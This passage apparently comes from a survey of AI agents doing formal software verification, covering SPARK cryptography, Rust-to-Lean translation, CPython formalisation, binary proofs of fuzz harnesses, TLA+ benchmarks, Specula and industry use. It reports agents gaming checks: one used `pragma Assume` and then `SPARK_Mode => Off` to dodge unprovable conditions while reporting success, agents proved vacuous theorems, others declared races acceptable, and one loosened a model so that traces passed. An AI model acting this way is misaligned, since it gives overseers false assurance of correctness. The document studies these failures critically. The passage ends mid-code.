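### Agents writing security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger trial of annotation. Philipp, who works at the German security firm secunet, had agents write and verify cryptography and network protocols in SPARK. The parts combine into a messaging client that runs on a small separation kernel instead of an ordinary operating system. He started with GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

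The collection has about 77,700 lines of code. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved all 49,280 verification conditions, though about a tenth of them belong to a hash map that a person wrote. The strength of the guarantee varies a lot:

| Software | What GNATprove proved | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 (established cryptography) | Results match a mathematical model | Official test vectors |
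| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and XMSS (post-quantum cryptography) | No run-time errors | Official test vectors |
| TLS 1.3, IKEv2 and SSH (network protocols) | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSL, strongSwan and OpenSSH |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing, and no run-time errors elsewhere | Unit tests |
| Hash map | Results match an abstract map | Unit tests |

"No run-time errors" means no overflow, no access outside an array and no reading of uninitialised data. An encryption routine that always returned zeros would meet this standard, even though its output would be wrong. So only tests provide evidence that the post-quantum cryptography and the protocols produce the right output.

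Three of the modules, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and SSH, together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of model usage. Philipp chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps. FrodoKEM took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. The developer's work took about 40 times as long, or 20 times after allowing for review and for writing the agents' instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison only illustrative, and it is hard to know how long an experienced SPARK developer would have taken.

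Some bugs survived the proofs. FrodoKEM's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the algorithm and wrong for the larger ones. Test vectors for the larger versions exposed it. In SSH, each encryption key is a hash of several fields in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
required:  HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session id)
written:   HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session id)
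```

Neither version can cause a run-time error, and no contract specified the order. The opening handshake succeeded because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH. If the same agent had written both ends of the connection, both might well have contained the same mistake and worked together without error.

In its first version of ML-KEM, the agent also used `pragma Assume` to silence conditions it couldn't prove, then reported success. After Philipp banned that, it began excluding code from verification with `SPARK_Mode => Off`. An automatic ban on this setting isn't practical, because code that opens network connections legitimately needs it, so a person has to review each use. Functional proofs don't cover timing, and a correct routine can leak a key through how long it takes to run, so Philipp used measurement tools to check for such leaks.

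Expert-written libraries can have such gaps too. Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in the high-assurance cryptographic libraries of Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified Rust.

### Translating Rust mechanically

Aeneas translates Rust into a functional program in Lean or another proof assistant. Rust suits this because its compiler already ensures that while one part of a program can change a piece of memory, no other part can use it. Aeneas can therefore replace changes to memory with ordinary values. Here is a Rust function that adds 1 to a number in place, followed by its Lean translation:

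```rust
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

```lean
def add_one (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1#u32
```

The Lean function returns the new number instead of overwriting the old one. `Result` records that the addition may fail. A `u32` can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so a proof that `add_one` succeeds needs a precondition that `x` is below that limit. The rest of the proof is ordinary Lean, with no pointers to reason about, and a model can use all of Lean's tactics and libraries.

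This depends on Rust's rules about memory, so Aeneas doesn't support code marked `unsafe`, which can bypass those rules, or threads that share changing data. The translator also becomes part of the trusted base. But it applies the same translation rules to every program, and Tolmach and Klaus point out that correcting one bad rule corrects every translation that used it. Developers can also prove the translation rules correct once, as the developers of the CompCert compiler did for C.

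### Checking every input up to a bound

Bounded model checking needs no invariants. The tool copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times, turns the result into one large formula, and has a solver search for an input that breaks an assertion. A check of `largest` with Kani might look like this:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(4)]
fn check_largest() {
    let a: [i32; 3] = kani::any();
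    let best = largest(&a);
    assert!(best >= a[0] && best >= a[1] && best >= a[2]);
    assert!(best == a[0] || best == a[1] || best == a[2]);
}
```

`kani::any()` stands for every possible value, so the check covers all 2⁹⁶ arrays of three integers, far too many to test. The tool also confirms that no loop can run longer than the limit, which makes the result a proof for arrays of this length.

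It gives no information about arrays of four elements. That hardly matters for `largest`, because a bug that appears only at length four would be odd. It matters a great deal for a program that copies its input into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length, because any check limited to 16 bytes would miss the overflow.

A Kani check is a sensible first step before a full proof of code that a model has just written. It takes a few lines, and a failure comes with a concrete input. If `largest` wrongly started from 0, Kani would report an array of negative numbers, which is more useful in a repair loop than Dafny's message that it couldn't prove an invariant.

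### When a model writes the translation

A model can also read the original code and write its own version in Lean. This works for any language and needs no special tool, but a proof about the new version doesn't carry over to the old one. Take this C function:

```c
int largest(const int *a, int n) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > best) best = a[i];
    return best;
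}
```

It returns 0 for [-4, -2]. A model asked to formalise it could easily produce the Lean function from earlier, which starts with the first element and is correct. Lean would then accept the proof of `largest_correct` even though the C program still had the bug, because nothing in the Lean file refers to the C file. Tolmach and Klaus add that a translation can drop an error path, or assume that a callback never re-enters the function that called it, without affecting the proofs.

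Differential fuzzing catches many such mistakes. A program generates inputs, runs the original and the translation on each, and reports any difference. About one in 1,000 random arrays of ten numbers has only negative elements, so 50,000 runs would expose the earlier bug dozens of times. But if the two versions differed on only one 32-bit value, 50,000 random values would have about a 1 in 86,000 chance of including it. The inputs therefore need to target boundaries and unusual cases. AWS's access-control language Cedar relies on the same kind of comparison. According to Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Cedar's production code is in Rust, and the proofs are about a separate reference version in Lean.

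Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, took this route with CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 put each function through four steps:

1. Copy the function into Lean line by line, including its error messages and the way its numbers wrap around when they get too large.
2. Run the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 awkward inputs. Any difference means that the copy is wrong.
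3. State a property that should always hold and prove it, or prove that it is false.
4. Have a second agent compare the work with the original and try to break it.

By November 2026, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, had passed all four steps. The Lean code totaled 613,318 lines. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

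The fourth step mattered most. In a first attempt, the agents copied every function and proved at least one thing about each, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a separate review passed. For example, the agents proved that if the function that counts the numbers in a range returns a number, that number is at least zero. A function that always crashes also satisfies this theorem. The reviewer now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy each theorem.

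Some proofs were useful and valid but still wrong about Python. In the copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, requests for memory always succeeded, but real ones can fail. Andrews and Zhang therefore also run each accepted statement against real Python. When a reviewer finds an accepted proof to be wrong, they withdraw everything that relied on it. In the file that implements enumerations, the number of accepted functions fell from 35 to 29 over several reviews before rising to 37 of 39.

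A proof that a program and its translation agree would be better than any number of tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that supports such proofs for translations from Rocq to Lean. The tool uses only the Rocq source to generate a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy, and the model must prove it for its own translation. The method doesn't otherwise restrict how the model writes the translation. This approach is much easier when the source language already has a precise logical meaning, as Rocq does. Python has no such definition, so in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language.

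### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A proof about source code does not cover the layers beneath it, such as the compiler and the language runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes how fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Verifying the compiled program instead extends the proof to the runtime and libraries, and means the compiler no longer has to be trusted. This approach works regardless of the source language, but until recently the proofs were far too long for anyone to write.

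Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an experiment with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. That solved much of the problem of where specifications come from, because each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short function that passes arbitrary bytes to the library. A simple one for cJSON, a C library for reading JSON data, would be:

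```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    cJSON *tree = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
    cJSON_Delete(tree);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls this function with millions of inputs and waits for a crash. The theorem makes the same claim about all of them:

```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
    the compiled harness exits normally,
    with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
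```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a total of 239 harnesses, each compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a small, regular instruction set. The proofs use a formal model of that processor and of Linux. Each instruction becomes a rule for changing registers and memory, and each loop needs an invariant about registers and memory addresses.

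The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are this long partly because they work at the level of machine code and must also cover the C library. Their length mainly affects the resources needed to produce and check them.

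How much a theorem guarantees depends on its harness. A version of cJSON that rejected every input would pass with the harness above, and the theorem does not cover functions that the harness never calls. Other harnesses assert correctness properties, such as that decoding an encoded message returns the original, so proving that no assertion fails also proves those properties. Fonseca lists several such properties among those proved, including agreement with a reference implementation.

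A theorem of this kind is false if the library has a bug that the harness can reach, so a failed proof can lead to the bug. Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Because these libraries had been through years of automated testing, this is some of the best evidence that proof finds bugs that tests miss. Proof can also find bugs that a model misses when it reads the code. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked.

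In a few places, the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The proof doesn't cover whether this description is right, so the team checked the interpreter against CPython by differential fuzzing, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

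The proofs don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries that load when the program starts, or hardware faults. The 64 MB limit is probably a minor restriction for most of these libraries, but the choice of platform is a larger one. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, while the experiment used musl, a much simpler C library. The proofs therefore apply to binaries that few people run, although a bug found in the C source usually affects every platform.

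### Leaving RISC-V and musl

A week later, Leip (2026) reported a first step towards verifying programs on x86 Linux, the platform that people do use, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Zellic and V12 had begun the project in mid-September, using frontier models under expert guidance. They modelled the x86 processor and the relevant parts of Linux in Lean, then proved a security property of a complete program compiled with glibc. The proof covers the program from when Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output.

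The move is hard partly because x86 has many more instructions than RISC-V, and partly because of glibc. Before a simple C program reaches its own `main` function, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. It also chooses among several hand-optimised versions of common routines according to the processor. One of these is `strcmp`, which compares two strings:

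| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the x86 processor Zellic used |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in `strcmp` | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Return points | 1 | 12 |

Because glibc's startup code calls `strcmp`, Zellic had to reason about the long version before proving anything about the program itself. The proof assumes the exact processor of Zellic's test machine, since glibc might choose another version on a different one. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Under the theorem, the program may crash during startup, but every run that reaches `main` ends as specified.

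This shows that proofs about x86 and glibc are possible, but does not yet show that they are possible at the scale of 239 harnesses. The program is still single-threaded and contains its own copy of glibc, whereas most Linux programs share one. A proof of `strcmp` should be reusable for other programs on the same processor, so later proofs should take less work, and whether the method spreads will depend on how much less. Fonseca mentions that another company, AutoResearch, has announced proofs about seven WebAssembly tools on both x86 and RISC-V.

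The most ambitious binary proof so far is for ARM. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents verified parts of `libsignal`, the Rust code behind the Signal messaging app. The theorems concern secrecy and authentication rather than crashes. One is that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages, and another is that a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft. The verified TLS code in F* has been proved to follow its protocol, but the protocol has not been proved secure, and Philipp's protocols have been proved only not to crash. The Signal proof connects the protocol's security to the machine instructions.

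A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs on their own. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a figure of over three million. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that a reader has to trust. Like the fuzz tests, the proof is about a harness. It covers one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of `libsignal` (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

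In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) welcomes binary verification because one model of a processor serves every programming language, but still considers the amount that must be trusted huge. The models of the processor and of a Linux process are long and easy to get slightly wrong, and a mistake in either could undermine every proof that uses it. But because so many proofs share these models, they are worth testing very thoroughly. The obvious way is to run the same instructions on the model and on a real processor and compare the results.

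## Having a model write formal designs of concurrent and distributed systems

The proofs about compiled libraries and Signal's code cover only single-threaded programs, as Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) points out. Databases and operating systems use many threads or computers at once, and their worst bugs often depend on the order of events, such as a message arriving late or a server crashing between two writes. The system can lose data even when every function meets its contract. Ordinary tests rarely produce the order that exposes such a bug, and real code has too much detail for a tool to explore every order. Engineers therefore describe the design in a separate formal model that leaves out most of that detail.

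### Two processes and one counter

TLA+ is the most common language for such designs. A TLA+ model has *states*, which are snapshots of all the variables, and *actions*, which are single steps from one state to the next. Any action whose conditions hold can happen next, so the TLA+ model covers every possible order of actions.

Suppose two processes, A and B, each add 1 to a shared counter `x`. Each reads `x` into its own copy, `tmp`, and later writes back the copy plus 1:

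```tla
---- MODULE Counter ----
EXTENDS Naturals
VARIABLES x, tmp, pc
Procs == {"A", "B"}

Init == /\ x = 0
        /\ tmp = [p \in Procs |-> 0]
        /\ pc  = [p \in Procs |-> "read"]

Read(p) == /\ pc[p] = "read"
           /\ tmp' = [tmp EXCEPT ![p] = x]
           /\ pc'  = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "write"]
           /\ x' = x

Write(p) == /\ pc[p] = "write"
            /\ x'  = tmp[p] + 1
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "done"]
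            /\ tmp' = tmp

Next == \E p \in Procs : Read(p) \/ Write(p)

Correct == (\A p \in Procs : pc[p] = "done") => x = 2
====
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. `pc` records what each process does next. `Correct` requires the counter to be 2 once both processes are done, but this run ends at 1:

| Step | A's copy | B's copy | Counter |
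|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | 0 | | 0 |
| B reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A writes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B writes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B overwrites A's update because it read the counter before A wrote that update. The four steps can happen in six orders, and the counter ends at 2 only in the two where one process finishes before the other starts.

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, looks for such failures by visiting every reachable state. This example has 13 of them. When TLC finds a violation, it returns the steps that led to it. Ten processes could interleave in about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ orders, but many orders lead to the same state, so TLC doesn't have to follow each one.

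Combining the read and the write into one action makes `Correct` true in every state. That fixes the program only if the real increment also happens in one step, for example because a lock protects it. Early coding agents often missed this distinction. An agent that found a race would often propose declaring race conditions acceptable, according to Computer Things, a newsletter by the TLA+ teacher Hillel Wayne.

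`Correct` is a *safety* property, which requires that something bad never happens. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as both processes finishing. Designs need both kinds, because a system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. In *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a typo prevents an election from ever starting, yet the check that there are never two leaders at once still passes. Liveness also needs *fairness* assumptions, which exclude runs where a process could always take its next step but never does.

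In *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), Wayne explains that every TLA+ property must apply to each run separately. TLA+ therefore can't directly express, for example, that a game is winnable, which requires only one successful run, or that 95% of requests finish within 5 milliseconds, which depends on many runs together.

P and Quint are alternatives to TLA+. P describes a system as state machines that exchange messages. Quint uses similar logic to TLA+ but looks more like an ordinary programming language. Language models have probably been trained on less of either than of TLA+.

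### A small instance and every size

Like a bounded check with Kani, a TLC run on two processes doesn't cover three, and larger instances soon take a lot of computation to check. The election example from Mészáros and colleagues has 38 states with three computers and more than a million with nine.

A proof can cover any number of processes. If each of N processes increments the counter in one step, the invariant is that the counter equals the number of finished processes. Both are 0 at the start, and each step adds 1 to both, so the counter is N when all have finished. This is the same reasoning as for a loop invariant. In a real protocol, the invariant also has to describe messages in transit and crashed servers. Agents have trouble finding such an invariant, as the incomplete proofs in TLAPS-Bench showed.

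Mészáros and colleagues report that their agents produced over 3,000 machine-checked Verus proofs from more than 16,000 pairs of TLA+ designs and properties. Some of the unproved properties may be false, so the success rate on true ones could be well above one in five.

### SysMoBench

A language model can write a valid TLA+ model that describes the wrong system. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, designed a benchmark to detect this. Its eleven systems are real programs:

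| Group | Systems | Lines of source code |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Asterinas operating system | Spinlock, mutex, read-write lock, ring buffer | 186 to 615 |
| Distributed systems | Etcd's and Redis's versions of Raft, Xline's replication, ZooKeeper's leader election | 2,159 to 5,360 |
| Programs generated by the PGo compiler | Queue, lock server, key-value store | 175 to 3,163 |

Raft is a protocol that lets several servers agree on the same log of entries even if some of them crash. For each system, the language model receives material such as source code and a list of the actions to include. The benchmark then makes four checks:

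1. **Syntax.** TLA+'s parser must accept the file.
2. **Execution.** TLC runs the TLA+ model. The score is the share of its actions that TLC reaches without an error.
3. **Conformance.** The benchmark records runs of the real code and compares them with the TLA+ model. The score is the share of the code's actions that match.
4. **Invariants.** TLC checks safety and liveness properties that the benchmark supplies. The score is the share that hold.

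A TLA+ model that fails an early check doesn't reach the later ones. In the first results, each language model had five tries with up to three rounds of correction, and the best one counted. The scores below are percentages for syntax, execution, conformance and invariants, in that order:

| Language model | Spinlock | Etcd's Raft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 25 / 8 / 69 |
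| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 / 80 / 100 | 48, then stopped |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 / 80 / 86 | 50, then stopped |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 / 100 / 80 / 100 | 50, then stopped |

Claude's 69% for invariants on Etcd is less impressive than it looks, since a TLA+ model that reaches few states has few chances to violate them. Across the benchmark, the generated TLA+ models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties, often because fairness assumptions were missing or wrong, but only 8.3% of the safety properties. The same language models did even worse in less common design languages. On the spinlock, none wrote a file that ran in Alloy or even parsed in PAT.

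In May 2026, SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, published results for eleven newer language models. Most scored near 100% on syntax, and execution scores ranged from 30% to 92%. The leading models averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Their invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest.

Models don't always get the syntax right, though. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on plain-language descriptions. At best, the parser accepted 26.6% of files and TLC passed 8.6%.

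### Textbook Raft and stale votes

The SIGOPS article gives an example of low conformance. The team asked Claude for a TLA+ model of Etcd's Raft code. The result passed the parser, ran in TLC and looked polished, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd. Many TLA+ examples are online, so a language model can write a plausible answer without using the code it was given.

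ZooKeeper, which helps other distributed systems coordinate, elects a leader by having servers exchange votes. Each server stores the latest vote from each other server, and a new vote replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet instead wrote a TLA+ model that adds every vote to a set:

```tla
Claude's version:   recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
ZooKeeper's code:   recvVotes' = [recvVotes EXCEPT ![sender] = newVote]
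```

(The second line is translated from ZooKeeper's Java code.) Suppose server C votes for A and then changes its vote to B. ZooKeeper keeps only the vote for B, but Claude's version keeps both, so C may count towards two majorities. TLC could then report an election failure that can't happen in ZooKeeper.

The same TLA+ model also excluded states that ZooKeeper does reach. When a message arrives from a later election round, the real server first updates its own round number and then processes the message. Claude merged the two steps into one condition that rejected such messages, so TLC would miss any bug that occurs after such a message arrives. This second kind of error is worse for verification because it produces no false alarm to investigate.

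Human experts leave similar gaps. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a step that is atomic in ZooKeeper's protocol but consists of several concurrent operations in its code. It also reports such gaps in published TLA+ models of MongoDB, etcd and other systems. These gaps help explain why Lim, writing for the testing company Antithesis, reported bugs in every Raft implementation the company had tested, even though researchers had proved the protocol itself correct.

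### Replaying recorded runs, and refinement

Trace validation is the usual way to connect a TLA+ model to code. Engineers add logging to the program, run it, and have TLC check whether the model allows the recorded sequence of steps. For the counter, a log in which both processes read 0 before either writes would show that a one-step increment is the wrong model. But if the processes never overlapped during logging, the wrong model would pass.

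SysMoBench now splits each log into single transitions, which record the state before, the action and the state after, so that a failure identifies the faulty action. It still can't check operations that the recorded runs never use, as happened with one of the lock's operations in a test of the read-write lock.

Trace validation predates coding agents and has found real bugs. In slides on the method, Kuppe lists a Raft program in which integer division let a candidate win without enough votes. With five servers, half rounded down is 2, so two candidates could both win. The method can also be fast. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that switching from breadth-first to depth-first search cut the time to check one trace from an hour to under a second.

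A refinement proof gives a stronger connection because it covers every run. It shows that each step of the code either matches an action in the design or changes nothing that the design describes. Suppose the design increments the counter in one step, while the code reads it and then writes the new value. If a lock protects the code, the read changes nothing in the design and the write matches the increment. Without the lock, B's write can leave the counter at 1 when the design requires 2, so the proof fails. The F* proof that a TLS implementation follows its protocol model makes a similar connection, but production distributed systems rarely have such a proof.

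### Agents that correct their TLA+ models against the code

An agent that must make a TLA+ model accept recorded runs can do so by making the model too permissive. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did this with Raft code from the database Kudu. The agent's model let a follower overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived, which made the recorded runs pass. But a delayed message could then erase an entry that the servers had already committed, and TLC reported the violation. The correct repair erased entries only when they conflicted with the leader's.

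Their system, Specula, therefore combines both checks. It reads a project's code, issue reports and history to work out what should always be true, writes TLA+ models, and corrects them until they accept the recorded runs and satisfy the protocol's invariants. It then runs TLC to search for violations and tries to reproduce each one in the real program. In ambiguous cases, the agent has to decide whether the code, the TLA+ model or the invariant is wrong. For instance, MongoDB can report an entry as committed before saving it to disk. This breaks a standard Raft guarantee, but the project's history showed that the developers had done so deliberately.

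With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.69 hours. One bug was a deadlock in the GCC compiler's threading library that had gone unnoticed for at least five years. The team reported 89 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

The feedback accounts for much of this. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while Claude Code found two on its own and three with standard TLA+ tools. Specula's TLA+ models also scored 100% on SysMoBench's checks for those systems, compared with 81% for Claude Code alone and 82% with the standard tools. The 46% average seems to understate what agents can now do, since Claude Code alone reached 70% on conformance, though the two figures come from different systems. Specula needs a strong language model. It found ten of the 62 bugs with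 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that none of this gives a formal guarantee, because the TLA+ model may omit something important. Liveness gets little attention, because 99.1% of Specula's invariants are safety properties. About 87% of the invariants cite the code or its comments as evidence, so Specula could treat a bug as intended behaviour, as happened with specifications of single functions.

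An agent may not need the source code. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only recorded runs of a small etcd program. The resulting counterexample matched an open etcd bug reported after the model's training cutoff.

In November 2026, Antithesis went further and proved designs correct. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote TLA+ models of the Raft libraries from etcd and HashiCorp, and the team alternated between model checking, testing, trace validation and proof. Each method exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. After fixes and workarounds, the team proved core safety properties of both designs, including that no term has two leaders. People chose which features to include in the models and reviewed the properties. The proofs cover the designs, but the evidence that the code matches them still comes from recorded runs. Antithesis sells the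 testing tool that produced those runs, but it has published the models and proofs for others to check.

### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. The post drew about a million views, and many people took it to mean that a prompt was now enough to produce verified software.

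Specula is good evidence that writing a formal model helps an agent find bugs cheaply. The model doesn't have to be right, because a developer can check each reported bug against the real code. This check matters because when Specula tried to reproduce violations in real programs, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% gave evidence that the TLA+ model or the invariant was wrong.

The report doesn't show how much formal methods contributed to finding the bugs. Specula found 49 of its 249 bugs while reading and modelling the code, before any model checking, and Opus 5.5 might have found some of the 16 in an ordinary code review. Running the same language model on the same code without Lean or TLA+ would help settle this.

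The fixes also don't show that the SDK is now correct. Tolmach and Klaus call the bugs real and the result good news, but argue that a run like this can't establish correctness if nobody has reviewed the model or the specification. For a concurrent design, they want an argument that the model includes all the relevant behaviour of the code. Antithesis's work on Raft, which took more than a couple of prompts, comes closer to providing one.

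## How companies have begun to use it

Companies deployed verified software before language models could write long proofs, so a verified product isn't evidence that a model helped build it. In the projects below, the developers describe what the model did.

| Project | What people did | What the model did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs | Chose the design and supervised closely | Wrote the checker and proved it consistent | Ships with Lean |
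| SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library | Kept responsibility for the main specifications and assumptions | Helped write the proofs | Microsoft is releasing the first verified algorithms |
| Project C2, Amazon's bug-finding service | Shared fixes with the affected projects | Looked for bugs, together with automated reasoning tools | In use at Amazon and open to selected customers |
| lean-zip, a compression library | Set the task and gave little guidance | Wrote the program and the proofs | Demonstration |
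| Lean Squad, a GitHub workflow | Almost nothing | Studied the code, then wrote specifications and proofs | Demonstration |
| AdaCore's SPARK memory routines | Wrote the original code, contracts and assertions | Repaired the proofs for a newer prover | Demonstration |

### Amazon

Amazon spent four years using Dafny to rewrite the engine that authorises requests to AWS, and put the new engine into service in 2024. It did most of that work before AI agents could write long proofs. AWS tests Cedar, its access-control language, by comparing the production Rust code with the verified Lean model on about 100 million random tests every night, according to notes by AI Engineer (2026) on a talk by Varun Pant. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that AWS Clean Rooms uses SampCert, a verified library that generates random noise to protect people's data.

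Amazon's Graviton5 servers use a hypervisor called the Nitro Isolation Engine to keep customers' virtual machines apart. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* describes an Isabelle proof that an operation on one virtual machine can't affect another's private state. Engineers proved the hypervisor's locks correct with Verus and with Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) explains that Amazon also uses Verus on other critical Rust code. The Isabelle proof is a quarter of a million lines long, and *Isabelle/HOL* notes that specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties take up much of it. The automation AWS describes for this proof is custom-built for Isabelle and is not a language model.

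Amazon does describe a large role for models in finding bugs. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) reports that models combined with automated reasoning found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. AWS is also applying the technique to its Aurora and DynamoDB databases and its EBS storage service. The bugs tend to be in code that handles errors and failures, which rarely runs but matters a great deal when it does. Many depend on the order of events. In Paxos, a protocol that lets machines agree on a value, the events in one round among three machines can occur in more than 90,000 orders, even if no messages are lost.

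Like Specula, Project C2 uses formal methods to find faults, so its results don't depend on a complete specification. But the count of 800 bugs doesn't show how many remain, and Brooker gave it while announcing a service that AWS is opening to customers.

### Cryptography at Microsoft and for Ethereum

Microsoft's clearest use of AI-assisted proof is in SymCrypt. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn the published standard for an algorithm into a Lean specification, and Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. The proof then shows that the translated code meets the specification. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that agents write some of the proofs, while experts remain responsible for important specifications and assumptions.

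The first releases cover SHA-3 and ML-KEM. Microsoft's guarantee for ML-KEM is much stronger than the one in Philipp's SPARK study, which covered only run-time errors. Cryptography suits this method because a standards body has already specified what the program must do, while most business software has no such specification.

Microsoft researchers have also studied agents that write Verus proofs, in *VeruSAGE* (2025) and other papers. These papers describe experiments on existing systems, not deployments.

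In work for the Ethereum Foundation, Runtime Verification, which sells verification, took an approach similar to Microsoft's. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating production Rust cryptography into Lean with Aeneas or a similar tool, Hax. Existing Lean libraries supplied the mathematical definitions, and two commercial provers, Aristotle and Aleph, completed the proofs. The provers therefore didn't have to decide what the code should do or how to represent it in Lean.

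### A proof checker that ships with Lean

People already use con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement unless the compiler or runtime beneath it has a fault. To guard against such faults, Joachim Breitner, the engineer in charge, used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with Aeneas that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions to let the same false proof through. De Moura reports that con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

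Building the proof checker con-leche took much more than a prompt. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Breitner began on 30 July by asking Claude for a different kind of checker, one that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of the library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned it and kept one useful by-product, a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from a few basic ones. Con-leche was in Lean's distribution by mid-October, and in November mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

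Claude could build a working version of a design, but an expert had to recognize that the design could never be made fast enough.

### lean-zip

zlib is a C compression library that a great many programs contain. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean with minimal guidance. De Moura describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it against the library's existing tests, and then proved properties of it. The main theorem, slightly simplified, is:

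```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
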